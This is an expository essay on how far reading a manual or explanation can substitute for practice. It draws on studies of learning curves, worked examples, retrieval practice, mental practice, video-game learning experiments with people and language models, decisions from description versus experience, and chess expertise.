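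Suppose also that reading a manual is worth 20 attempts. The reader's first attempt is then like a non-reader's twenty-first, and takes 60 × 21^(−0.3), or about 24 seconds, compared with 60 for a non-reader's first. On their hundredth attempts, the reader takes about 14 seconds and the non-reader 15. An experimenter who tested them on their first attempts would see a large benefit from the manual, while one who tested them on their hundredth might not notice any difference. In both tests the reader is 20 attempts ahead, having skipped the 20 slowest, which would have taken about 11 minutes altogether. If the manual takes half an hour to read, the learner would have done better to start practising, unless attempts are expensive or dangerous.

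The power law may not be the right curve for individual learners. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies that compared it with an exponential curve. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that the power law fitted better in all 15 of their sets of data, which were averaged over participants. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted each person separately in 17 sets of data, and the exponential fitted better for most people.

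On an exponential curve, each attempt closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a learner's current time and their best possible time. Suppose that Ana closes 20% of her gap on each attempt and Ben closes 2% of his. If they start with the same gap, their average gap shrinks by 11% on the first attempt, but by only about 2% per attempt once Ana has almost nothing left to gain. The average therefore slows down in the way a power law does, even though each of them learns at a constant rate.

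If individual learning curves are exponential, the benefit of reading fades faster. Suppose a first attempt at a task takes 60 seconds, nobody can get below 10, and each attempt closes 5% of the remaining gap. A learner whose reading is worth 20 attempts starts at about 28 seconds, but by the hundredth attempt, learners who did and didn't read both take about 10 seconds.

Both curves also assume that improvement is fastest at the start, which is not always true. When Evans and colleagues reanalysed the same 17 experiments and one more, an exponential curve with a slow beginning fitted best in a clear majority of the tasks. Alphabet arithmetic, in which people check sums such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F, can show such a delay. People improve little while they are counting, then speed up abruptly when they begin to remember the answers. Plateaus of other kinds tend to disappear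 when the experimenter explains the best strategy at the start and allows rests, so brief advice can change the shape of the curve as well as its starting point.

These formulas assume that readers and non-readers end up at the same speed. Tom would be an exception if he had settled into typing with four fingers. The level people reach also depends on how they practise, a point emphasised in the literature on deliberate practice in chess and music. The formulas also cover only speed on tasks that the learner can already complete. The woman on the jetty has no T(1) because she cannot swim a length.

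### Studying solutions instead of finding them

In 1959 a professor of mathematics education wrote that the best way to teach children to solve problems was to give them lots of problems. John Sweller, an Australian psychologist, came to doubt this. He and Graham Cooper compared ordinary problem solving in algebra with the study of worked examples, which are problems with complete step-by-step solutions. A typical problem is to solve a = ag + b for a. The worked example shows each step: a − ag = b, so a(1 − g) = b, so a = b / (1 − g). A worked example is a short record of an expert's practice, cleaned up for a beginner.

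Their 1985 paper included four experiments on worked examples, in which school students either solved a series of problems or alternated between studying an example and solving a similar problem. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, a set of notes on the paper, Matuschak reports that, with equal study time, the students who had seen examples took roughly half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors. The advantage disappeared when the test problems differed even modestly from the ones studied.

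Sweller's explanation is that beginners solve problems by searching. They compare what they have with what they want, try a move and compare again, which uses up the working memory they need to notice the pattern. A worked example spares them this search. The experiments show that, at the very start, beginners can learn more from an hour divided between reading solutions and finding them than from an hour spent only on finding them. They do not show that study can replace practice, because the example group also solved problems, though only half as many.

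The layout of the text matters a good deal. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews geometry experiments by Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller in which the solution was separate from the diagram it referred to. Students who studied these examples did no better than students who solved the problems, and were slower on the later test. When the experimenters wrote the steps into the diagram, so that students no longer had to look back and forth, the advantage of examples returned.

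*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 results from 55 studies, from primary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48, where g is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. This means that the average student who had examples did better than about 68% of the students who did not. Correct examples alone worked better than sets that included incorrect ones. The benefit was smaller when students were asked to explain the examples to themselves, which is surprising because this is a popular recommendation.

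One objection to this comparison is that few good teachers leave beginners to struggle alone. *The worked-example effect*, by Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, addresses it by comparing two versions of a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that gives hints and corrections at each step. One group used the standard program, and the other used a version with worked examples from which the program gradually removed steps for the student to fill in. In the first of two experiments, the students with examples learned a comparable amount in less time. The time saved is a direct measure of their head start over students who also had good feedback.

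David Klahr and Milena Nigam compared teaching with discovery in 2004, in a study of 112 children aged about eight to ten. The children had to learn to run a fair comparison by changing only one thing at a time. They rolled different balls down ramps whose slope, surface and length they could change. In one group, an adult set up good and bad experiments and explained why each was good or bad. In the other, the children went on designing their own experiments without explanation. Afterwards, 77% of the taught children and 23% of the others met the standard for mastery. A week later, the children who had mastered the method criticised science posters about equally well, whichever group they came from.

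The discovery group's practice gave poor feedback. A ball rolls down the ramp whether or not the comparison is fair, so a child who had changed two things at once saw a result but no sign that the comparison was unfair. Klahr and Nigam showed that a few minutes of explanation works better than practice without informative feedback. David Dean and Deanna Kuhn extended the comparison in 2007 with three groups of 15 fourth-graders, two of which worked on such problems over about ten weeks. The children who worked on the problems without being taught the method learned it and did well later, while the benefit of teaching without further practice did not last. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Klahr and Nigam again measured mostly an early advantage.

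The benefit of worked examples shrinks and then reverses as learners improve. Likourezos and Kalyuga count this expertise-reversal effect among the field's established findings. In experiments that Slava Kalyuga and colleagues published in 2001, trade apprentices learned to program industrial switching circuits. Those who studied worked examples did better at first, but after more training those who solved problems did better. Someone who already has the routine gains nothing from following another person's steps and loses a chance to use their own. A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues measured the reversal for instruction in general. Beginners did about half a standard deviation better with more guidance, while learners with good prior knowledge did about 0.4 standard deviations better with less.

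Atkinson and colleagues make the same distinction using Anderson and colleagues' stages. Examples are most useful while learners are still copying solutions or beginning to form rules, but solving problems makes performance automatic. They add that experts may return to studying other experts to refine their style. The usefulness of examples to beginners does not fit well with Aristotle's view that medical collections are useful only to the experienced. However, a worked example gives novices what Aristotle said they lacked, a particular case with the right treatment already chosen.

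### When trying beats more reading

Sweller and Cooper tested their students soon after the lesson, but the results can differ when the test comes later. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had 120 university students read short passages on scientific topics for seven minutes. The students then either read the passage again for seven minutes or wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. The experimenters tested some students after five minutes, others after two days and the rest after a week.

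| Delay before the test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

The gap after a week was about 0.8 standard deviations. In another experiment with 180 students, those who read the passage in four sessions remembered 40% a week later, while those who read it in one session and recalled it in the other three remembered 61%. The students who only read were the most confident that they would remember it. Christopher Rowland's 2014 meta-analysis found that recalling had an average advantage over rereading of about 0.5 standard deviations.

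These experiments compare two ways of remembering a text, and reciting a passage is not a skill in the way that swimming or proving theorems is. The results are relevant to the first attempt of someone who read the manual last week rather than this morning, and who may have forgotten more than half of it. Even for a purely verbal task, using what one has read helps more than rereading it.

*After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term performance than example study* (2025) extends the point to mathematics. The experimenters had 166 Dutch fifth-graders, who had already had some instruction, either study worked examples or solve practice problems. Some children got simple tasks and others got complex ones. The two methods did not differ significantly on a test five minutes later, but a week later the children who had solved problems did better on both simple and complex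 tasks. In other studies, an early lead disappeared by the delayed test but did not reverse. Lewis and Barron found that people who learned from demonstrations initially finished a task faster than people who had explored it on their own, but the groups did not differ a week later.

A learner may also get more out of an explanation after a failed attempt. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, calls this productive failure. In one of his lessons, students get a table of goals scored by several footballers over many seasons and have to invent a measure of which player is the most consistent. They rarely arrive at the standard deviation, which the teacher then explains. For comparison, other students get the explanation first and then work on the same problem.

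Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies of this design in 2021, with 166 comparisons. Trying first was better by g = 0.36 on average, and by as much as 0.58 when the lessons followed Kapur's method closely. Students who tried first understood more and handled new kinds of problem better, and they were no worse at carrying out the standard procedure. For children in about the second to fifth grades, and for general skills such as designing experiments, the results tended to favour instruction first. Klahr and Nigam's children were of that age and were learning that kind of skill, so the findings are compatible. Correcting for unpublished studies raised the average estimate to 0.87. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, which is a reason to trust the uncorrected figure more.

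This result fits Aristotle's view better, since about an hour of failed attempts was apparently enough experience to improve what these students learned from the explanation. The comparison doesn't measure skill on a first attempt, because every student had attempted something before the test. It suggests that the head start a text gives depends on when the learner reads it, and that reading everything before trying anything is often a poor plan, at least for older students.

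### Watching, imagining and explaining movements

The intuition against learning from books is strongest for bodily skills, and people can misjudge how much they have learned without moving. Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien studied this in 2018 in six experiments with a total of 2,225 participants. In one, people watched a video of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who watched it 20 times were more confident that they could do the trick than those who watched it once. Reading the instructions or thinking about the trick for a comparable time did not increase confidence in the same way.

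In the next three experiments, people also tried the skills themselves. Those who watched a video repeatedly expected to do better at throwing darts, the moonwalk and an online game, but they did no better than people who had watched once. Kardas and O'Brien think that viewers learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. In the last experiment, people watched someone juggling, and those who then briefly held the pins became less sure that they had improved. These results concern first attempts after a few minutes with a short clip, so they leave open whether the watchers would have gone on to learn faster.

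In 2006 Derek Ashford, Simon Bennett and Keith Davids pooled experiments in which people practised a movement with or without first seeing a demonstration. Demonstrations improved the form of the movement by about 0.8 standard deviations, but improved its outcome, such as whether a ball hit the target, by only about 0.2.

Some athletes rehearse movements in their heads, which psychologists call mental practice. A careful reader of a swimming manual might do something similar. A 1994 meta-analysis by James Driskell, Carolyn Copper and Aidan Moran covered 35 studies and more than 3,000 people. Compared with no practice, mental practice improved performance by 0.53 standard deviations and physical practice by 0.78. Mental practice helped more with tasks that are largely about deciding what to do, such as finding a way through a maze, than with tasks of strength or coordination, and its benefit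 faded over the following weeks.

Later estimates of the benefit are mostly lower. Adam Toth and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with 37 newer studies and found a correlation of 0.13 between mental practice and performance, equivalent to roughly 0.26 standard deviations, or half the earlier figure. A 2021 meta-analysis of 55 studies of imagery in sport, by Bianca Simonsmeier and colleagues, estimated the benefit at 0.43 standard deviations and found that combining imagery with physical practice worked better than physical practice alone. In 2025 Yuxin Liu and colleagues, with 86 studies of athletes, also reported that imagery improves performance. These results favour mental practice as a supplement to physical practice. Most of the participants had at least tried the movement, and many were trained athletes, so they could imagine a sensation they had felt, while a person who has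 never been in deep water would have to make one up.

A 1908 experiment by the American psychologist Charles Judd comes closer to testing how an explanation affects a physical skill. Two groups of boys threw darts at an underwater target, which appeared out of place because light bends at the surface. One group had first learned the theory of this bending. With the target 12 inches down, the two groups did about equally well, since both had to get the feel of the throw. When Judd moved the target up to 4 inches below the surface, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making the errors they had learned by practising at 12 inches.

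Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tested the idea again in 1941 with 90 boys shooting air guns. The boys with the fullest explanation took about eight shots on average to reach three hits in a row, against about nine for boys with no explanation, and they kept a similar lead when the depth changed. Judd's result suggests that the explanation helps more with the second task than with the first, because the theory holds at any depth, while a throw tuned to one depth is as specific as the rule for ringing Mary.

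## Experiments that teach the same task by text and by experience

Judd's boys adjusted faster once they understood how light bends in water, but his results don't show how many practice throws the explanation replaced. Measuring that requires a task that is new to all participants, takes minutes to learn and produces a score on every attempt. Old video games meet these requirements, and many came with a printed manual.

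*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) used Frostbite, a game from the early 1980s. The player jumps between drifting ice floes to build an igloo, and has to find out which passing animals are food and which are dangerous. The participants were online workers who had never played it, and the experimenters told them only which keys to use.

One group started playing straight away. A second group first read the original manual and answered a few questions to check their understanding. A third watched an 86-second video of a game that beat 79% of the games in an earlier round. A fourth had no help and played a version with blurred animals, so they could not tell a fish from a bird.

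| Before the first game | People | Mean score in the first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |
| Watched the video | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| No help, blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |

On their first attempt, the readers scored about five times as much as people without help. The woman on the jetty does badly on her first attempt, but Frostbite requires only presses of the arrow keys and space bar, which everyone in the experiment could already manage. The readers also did better than the people who watched the video, but the intervals overlap, and by a rough calculation from them a gap that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether reading an explanation works better than watching a recording of someone else's practice.

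The blurred group did no worse than the group that could see the animals, which suggests that ordinary knowledge of fish and birds helps little in Frostbite. Birds in the game push the player around, which real birds are too light to do. The manual was useful because it explained what each object does in this game. Tsividis and colleagues add that the people who watched the video might have copied what they saw, but the readers had no moves to copy, so they probably worked out how the game behaves and used that to plan.

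The paper also converts the benefit into playing time. People without help took about five minutes to reach about 1,000 points, a score both helped groups exceeded in their first game. The conversion is rough, and five minutes seems too low for the manual. The readers scored well above 1,000. The paper's learning curves also plot each person's best score so far, which tends to rise with every extra game even if the player is not improving, whereas 1,848 is an average of single games. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the time people spent reading.

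The experiment has two larger limits. The experimenters chose Frostbite because people do especially well at it compared with learning programs, so understanding probably helps in it, and they did not try manuals with the other three games in the study. They also reported the groups' scores for only the first game of Frostbite, although everybody played for 15 minutes, so we can't tell whether the manual gave its readers a lasting lead or the others caught up by the third game.

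### Passing a game down a chain

People who write manuals know the whole game, but much of the advice people get comes from someone who has tried a thing a few times and only partly understood it. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tested whether that sort of advice can build up. They used a transmission chain, in which each person tries the task and passes advice to the next.

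Eighty people formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple games in which coloured squares stand for keys, monsters, boulders and so on, without being told what the colours meant. They had two lives in each game. Afterwards they wrote a message for the next person in the chain, who read it before playing and could then edit, add to or delete it before passing it on. Part of everyone's pay depended on how well their successor did.

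The first people in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later person completed about 1.5 more levels on average than the one before, so the eighth completed about ten more than the first. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. They split each lone player's record into pairs of lives and compared the first pair with the first person in a chain, the second pair with the second person, and so on. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player in about the same number of lives. By this comparison, the message helped the eighth person, who came after fourteen lives of other people's play, roughly as much as playing those fourteen lives themselves would have.

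They also measured the area under each game's learning curve, which is larger when players get far quickly. Across the games, the areas for chains and for lone players had a correlation of 0.87, so games that were slow for one were usually slow for the other. The evidence that chains learned as fast as individuals is the levels the two groups reached, since the correlation would be just as high if chains took twice as long at every game.

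The match is surprising because each new person in a chain had to start again from the first level, while a lone player restarted at the level where they had died and kept any quickness their fingers had gained. But every reader also played, so the eighth person's result reflects both a message and up to two lives of their own practice. The experiment did not test what a reader could do with a single life or without any fumbling at the start. The gain from the first person to the eighth is better evidence for the text, because both had two lives. Since the readers also practised, the chains only partly test the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a series of students could not learn the saxophone from one another's notes.

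The median message grew from two sentences to six along the chain. Early messages were mostly about what to reach and what to avoid, and later writers added more general strategy, such as not getting boxed in. The next player tended to do better when a message included concrete statements about how the game works or what to do. Length made no difference once the researchers controlled for the kinds of sentence in a message, and admissions of ignorance did not clearly help.

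People who did well edited the message more than people who did badly. This may be why a chain often recovered after one member failed. Someone who died on the first level tended to leave the text alone, so the next person could still use what the last good player had written. An apprentice whose master forgets a trick can't recover it this way. Scores still varied widely from person to person in some games, particularly those that required dexterity at the keyboard.

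### Advice and experience as evidence for the same rule

The chains show that advice helps, but not how a player combines it with what happens on the screen. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) studied both questions with ten games of the same type. The study analysed data from 120 people in three groups of 40. One group learned only by playing, another also received a message from an earlier human player, and the third received a message that a computer program had written after playing. Each person had 15 lives to complete four levels of a game.

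Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped most in games whose rules were hard to guess. In one, players push blocks together to turn them into other kinds of block, and those whose advice mentioned this discovered the essential combinations much sooner. In four of the games, players who had read a warning about a danger died from it 37% to 67% less often. Human advice made little difference in games that were mostly about shooting quickly or moving precisely, where a player may know what to shoot and still press the key too late.

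About 11% of the messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green squares were dangerous. The person who read it avoided green for the first three attempts, while other players touched green squares about five times on average over the same period. One person's behavior is only an illustration, but a program that read a similar warning behaved the same way.

That program is the researchers' theory of how people learn from advice and experience together. It keeps a set of 20 candidate theories, each of which is a complete set of rules for the game, written as a small program that the computer can run. It judges them by a version of Bayes' rule:

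P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory, E is what has happened in play, and L is the message. The left side is the probability that the theory is right, given E and L. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program works out the right side for each theory and then scales the results to add up to 1. P(T) is the theory's probability before any evidence, which is higher for theories with fewer rules. P(E | T) is how probable the events would be if the theory were true, which the program estimates by replaying its own moves 20 times under that theory's rules. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed the theory would write this message. To estimate it, the researchers gave a language model a description of the theory, asked it for advice to a new player, and calculated how likely the model was to produce the message.

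Suppose that a player, before seeing any evidence, thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that yellow squares kill. Then she reads "watch out for yellow". Someone who believed that yellow kills would write this 30% of the time, and someone who believed it was harmless would write it 3% of the time, perhaps by mixing up the colours. The message is therefore ten times as likely if yellow kills, so the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

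She plays a life and dies while touching both a yellow square and an orange square. The probability of such a death is 90% if yellow kills and 30% if it does not, since the orange square might have killed her. The death therefore triples the odds that yellow kills, to 30 to 4, or 88%. If she had read nothing, the odds would be 3 to 4, or 43%. The order of the evidence makes no difference, because reading multiplies the odds by ten and the death multiplies them by three, whichever comes first.

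Now suppose the warning was wrong. After reading it, she thinks there is a 71% chance that yellow kills, so she avoids yellow, gets no further evidence and stays at 71%. Suppose the chance of surviving a touch is 5% if yellow kills and 95% if it is harmless. Touching a yellow square once and surviving would then lower her estimate to about 12%, but the warning gives her a reason not to try. Text can therefore reduce what a learner gets from practice, and a beginner who had no warning and touched yellow by accident would be better off.

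Advice reduced the program's median attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. The messages that helped people also tended to help the program, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.2. The program could not use some of what people wrote, such as encouragement, comparisons with films, or advice to take time and look for safe patterns, because these are not rules of the game.

The formula treats reading and playing as two sources of the same information, the rules of the game. This describes these games well. When the researchers gave the program the true rules, it solved most games within its first life, so a player that can plan quickly and move accurately had little else to learn. The formula has no term for getting better at aiming, and human advice helped least in the games that required aiming.

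### Programs that read the manual

Programs that learn only by trial and error need far more play than people do. In the games that Tsividis and colleagues studied, people needed minutes to beat the scores that a leading program reached after 115 hours. An obvious idea is to let the program read the manual. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay did this in 2012 with the strategy game Civilization II, but they had to design much of the link between words and game by hand.

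*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used the manuals that Atari printed for its customers. Its hardest case was Skiing, in which the player steers down a slope, passing between gates and avoiding trees. A program gets its score only at the end of the run, so the score doesn't show which of many turns was the mistake. One of the best programs had needed about 80 billion frames to master the game, more than 40 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

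Their system first searched the manual for passages about the goal and about each object. It then asked a language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a player who wants to win should hit a tree. If the answer was no, the learning program lost 5 points whenever it touched a tree, and if the answer was yes, it gained 5. In other respects it learned by trial and error as before. The program did not learn how to steer from the manual, but the manual made it possible to give feedback at the moment of a collision, which the game gave only at the end.

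The resulting skier was about 60% better than random play and fell about 50% short of the best program. It used far fewer frames, although the paper puts the saving at more than tenfold in one place and a thousandfold in another. Wu and colleagues also changed tennis, Pac-Man and Breakout so that they too gave a score only at the end. In tennis, the basic learner lost by 23 points without the manual and by 5 with it. With the ordinary scoring, which rewards play throughout, Wu and colleagues found that the manual did not raise final scores, though they report that it still speeded up learning. Klahr and Nigam's children, who also practised with poor feedback, gained from explanation for a similar reason.

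Later systems drop the learning program and give the text to a language model that chooses the moves itself. The model's network does not change during play, so any benefit comes from what the model can do with the text immediately. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari games into written descriptions of the screen and tested small models with about 7 or 8 billion adjustable values. A short summary of the manual or a sample of expert play more than doubled the models' scores, on average across the two kinds of help, but the models stayed below a tenth of human scores in over 90% of cases.

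Larger models made better use of text. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, with and without the official hint booklets, which contain graded and often cryptic clues but no step-by-step solution. GPT-5, a leading model that year, got through 37.8% of the average game without the booklet and 70.0% with it. A weaker model, GPT-OSS 120B, went only from 12.0% to 18.1%. Hints are more useful to a player who can work out when they apply, as Aristotle said of medical books. These scores probably understate what text contributed, because people have written a great deal about the games online, and even the models without booklets may have read about them in pretraining.

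*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) avoided that difficulty by using 70 newly invented games. The player sees a short line of symbols and has to discover by experiment both the rules and how to win. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that was by then a generation old, won 18 of the 70. When the researchers gave it a brief description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no strategies or move sequences, it won 69. In the remaining game it passed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them. With the descriptions, it also almost stopped using the sandbox, where players can try things out safely.

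For this model and these games, a few lines of text replaced nearly all the experimenting. The researchers ran most games once and counted a game as won if any run succeeded, but that can't explain a difference of 51 games.

Other games are hard even for players who know the rules. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual puzzles played on a screen with a mouse. In some of them, a legal move that looks like progress can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and the game gives no sign of this until several moves later. Telling the models the rules improved their knowledge of the rules far more than their success at the puzzles. The models chose moves by how much visible progress they made and paid too little attention to which moves would still be available later. When told that a position was lost, they restarted, but most reached a dead end again, even with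 a memory of the first failure. GPT-6 Astra still completed 91.7% of the tasks, but no model solved the hardest version of one puzzle, Bolt Unscrew.

The human player who served as a comparison completed all of them. This person reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels but kept starting again. The models have much the same trouble as Ryle's chess player, who knows every maxim but cannot see which one fits. Such a player needs to get better at looking ahead, and a list of rules does not provide that skill.

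Experiments with models can also directly compare a full record of every move and result in a game with short lessons drawn from it. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 new games with hidden and often perverse rules, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Each model played a game five or ten times. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 when it kept the full record and 40.4 when it wrote short lessons after each game. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well with both, averaging 48.2 with the full record and 48.8 with lessons.

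The likely advantage of the record is that it keeps the evidence available to re-examine. A summary takes less space, but any errors in it can mislead whoever relies on it. In one run, a model saw a single combination of ingredients fail and wrote itself a rule against many similar combinations, including one that would have worked. This is the same mistake as that of the player who read that green was dangerous, except that the model wrote the bad advice itself.

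### Being told the odds

In all these games, each rule always holds, and one clear sentence can state it completely. But many decisions involve chance. A person can read the odds or get a sense of them by trying an option repeatedly.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared learning from text with learning from experience by giving 100 students the same choices between two gambles. Half the students read descriptions of the gambles and chose one. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked, seeing a payoff each time, before making one choice for real money.

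| Risky option | Certain option | Chose the risky option after reading the odds | Chose the risky option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The rare event is getting nothing in the first gamble, a big win in the second and a big loss in the third. People who had read the odds chose as if the rare event was important, while people who had sampled chose as if it hardly mattered. Neither group consistently made better choices. The risky option is worth 3.2 on average in each of the first two gambles, slightly more than the certain 3, and the samplers chose it more often than the readers in the first but less often in the second.

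Hertwig and colleagues illustrated the difference with childhood vaccination. Parents who read about side effects learn that a serious reaction can happen, while a doctor who has vaccinated thousands of children may never have seen one. The samplers in the experiment had much less experience than the doctor, typically pressing the buttons about 15 times in all, or about seven times per button. The chance of never seeing a 10% outcome in seven tries is 0.9^7, or 48%, so nearly half of the people who sampled such a gamble that often would not know that the big win or loss existed.

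Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that samplers choose differently from readers because small samples often miss rare events, not because samplers treat rare events differently. Samplers' choices make sense given the frequencies they saw. Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell supported this in 2008. They gave some participants a written description of the outcomes that other people had drawn, and the readers and the samplers chose in much the same way.

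In 2009 Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart had people sample each option 40 times and arranged the outcomes to match the true odds exactly. The gap shrank but did not disappear. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig covered more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained when there was almost no sampling error. The size of the gap also depended on the kind of gamble, particularly on whether one option was certain.

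In these experiments, text therefore mostly provides a larger sample. A sentence stating the odds can sum up thousands of trials, more than any learner could go through alone, and rarer events take more trials to discover. This is a strong argument for reading about dangers such as a drug's rare side effects before trying anything.

The order of text and experience can also matter, unlike in the Bayesian formula. Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack reported in 2008 that people who were warned about a rare loss after a run of choices without one went on taking more risks than people who were warned at the start. A run of lucky choices seems to make people worse at using a warning, whereas failed attempts made Kapur's students better at using an explanation.

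## What the records of chess players show about study and play

Frostbite takes minutes to learn, so experimenters could watch people learn it from the start. Most skills people care about take years, and no researcher can make one group of volunteers read for a decade while another group practises. Psychologists have therefore mostly used chess to study learning on that scale. The rules fit on a page, but reaching a high level takes years. Federations keep players' old Elo ratings, so researchers can follow players through their careers. Chess also has an enormous literature, which makes it a good place to look for evidence on whether reading can replace practice in a difficult skill.

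The Austrian writer Stefan Zweig imagined such a case in *Chess Story*, a novella published in 1942. The Gestapo hold a Viennese lawyer, Dr B., alone in a hotel room with nothing to read, to make him talk. While waiting for an interrogation, he steals a book from an officer's coat. It contains only the moves of 150 master games, and he has hardly touched a chessboard since school.

At first the notation means almost nothing to him. He uses his checked bedspread as a board, makes pieces out of bread, and plays through the games. Within weeks he can follow them in his head and has begun to see why the masters moved as they did. After a few months he knows every game by heart and they no longer occupy him, so he starts to play against himself. As Black he has to forget what he has just planned as White, and the effort drives him to a breakdown. Later, on a ship to Buenos Aires, he meets passengers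 who are losing to the world champion. He recognises the position as very like one in his book and tells them how to draw. Then he plays the champion and wins, but in a second game he becomes feverish and confused and has to stop.

Reading the notation alone gave Dr B. almost nothing. Replaying the games gave him the position he recognised on the ship. Playing against himself made him choose moves, but his opponent was exactly as strong as he was and could never surprise him. People who say they learned chess from books usually mean that they replayed games or solved positions, which involves guessing and checking as well as reading. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that a few months with one book can prepare a lawyer to beat a world champion. Zweig made the champion Dr B.'s opposite, a man who can barely write, cannot follow a game without a board in front of him, and first learned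 by watching a village priest play.

### Patterns and principles

The best-known psychological account of what players might gain from replaying games began with tests of memory. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters could reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position with about 25 pieces for five seconds and then tried to reconstruct it. On the first try the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage.

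The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board in chunks, meaning familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king with its rook and pawns, so he had only a handful of things to remember. The way people set up the pieces supported this. They put them down in bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and the pieces within a burst were usually related, for instance because one defended another. From a computer model of this process, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chunks, a figure that *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess* still uses in its summary of the field. To learn that many in ten years, a player would have to learn about 14 a day.

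Later work changed parts of this account. Neil Charness showed in 1976 that giving players another task between seeing a position and recalling it did little harm to their recall, so they could not have been holding the patterns in short-term memory, as Chase and Simon had supposed. Fernand Gobet and Simon found in the 1990s that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, probably because scattered pieces sometimes form a familiar group. They also proposed that strong players build some chunks into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawns and pieces typical of one opening, and slots for details that vary from game to game. Their model needed about 300,000 chunks to match the recall of masters. Beginners seem to use patterns as well. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which novices relied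 heavily on familiar arrangements and treated real positions differently from random ones.

Recognising patterns is not enough to play well. In 1990 Anders Ericsson and Mary Harris trained someone with no experience of chess to reconstruct positions. After about 50 hours this person could recall positions almost as well as a master, but had no matching skill at the game. In template theory, patterns are useful because players link them to possible moves, and this person had no such links.

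A written principle doesn't supply the patterns or the links. A castled king usually stands on the back row behind three pawns. If those pawns have not moved and nothing guards the row, an enemy rook that lands there gives checkmate. Primers explain this, and beginners understand it quickly. They still lose to it because in a real game some piece usually guards the row until an exchange draws it away. A strong player notices the three unmoved pawns long before that. Other principles are too general. "Put your rooks on open files", meaning columns without pawns, is good advice in so many positions that it seldom helps a player choose a move. Ryle imagined a chess player with this trouble, who knew every maxim but could not tell when to use it.

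A book listing 50,000 patterns, each with its move, would fill 10,000 pages at five to a page, and the reader would still have to recognise them at a glance. Records of games are more practical because they show the patterns in the settings where they occur. A tournament game may take four hours, but someone can play through a master's game in 15 minutes and so see about 16 times as many positions per hour, though without having to choose the moves.

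### Hours alone and hours at the board

Whether players gain more from such study or from playing became part of a larger debate when Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) published *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They argued that experts are mostly people who have done a great deal of deliberate practice, usually from childhood. By this they meant effortful activities designed to improve performance. Their data came from musicians. They did not count performing or playing tournament games as deliberate practice, because a player who is trying to win will tend to choose what already works.

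In this literature, chess "study" includes working through the record of a master game. The player covers the moves, decides what to play, then uncovers the master's move and, if it differs from his own, tries to work out why. This gives him feedback on every move. He also studies by solving composed positions, going over his lost games and memorising openings. All of this can involve a book, but most of it is practice, because the player makes attempts and checks them. Comparing hours of study with hours of play therefore mainly compares two forms of practice.

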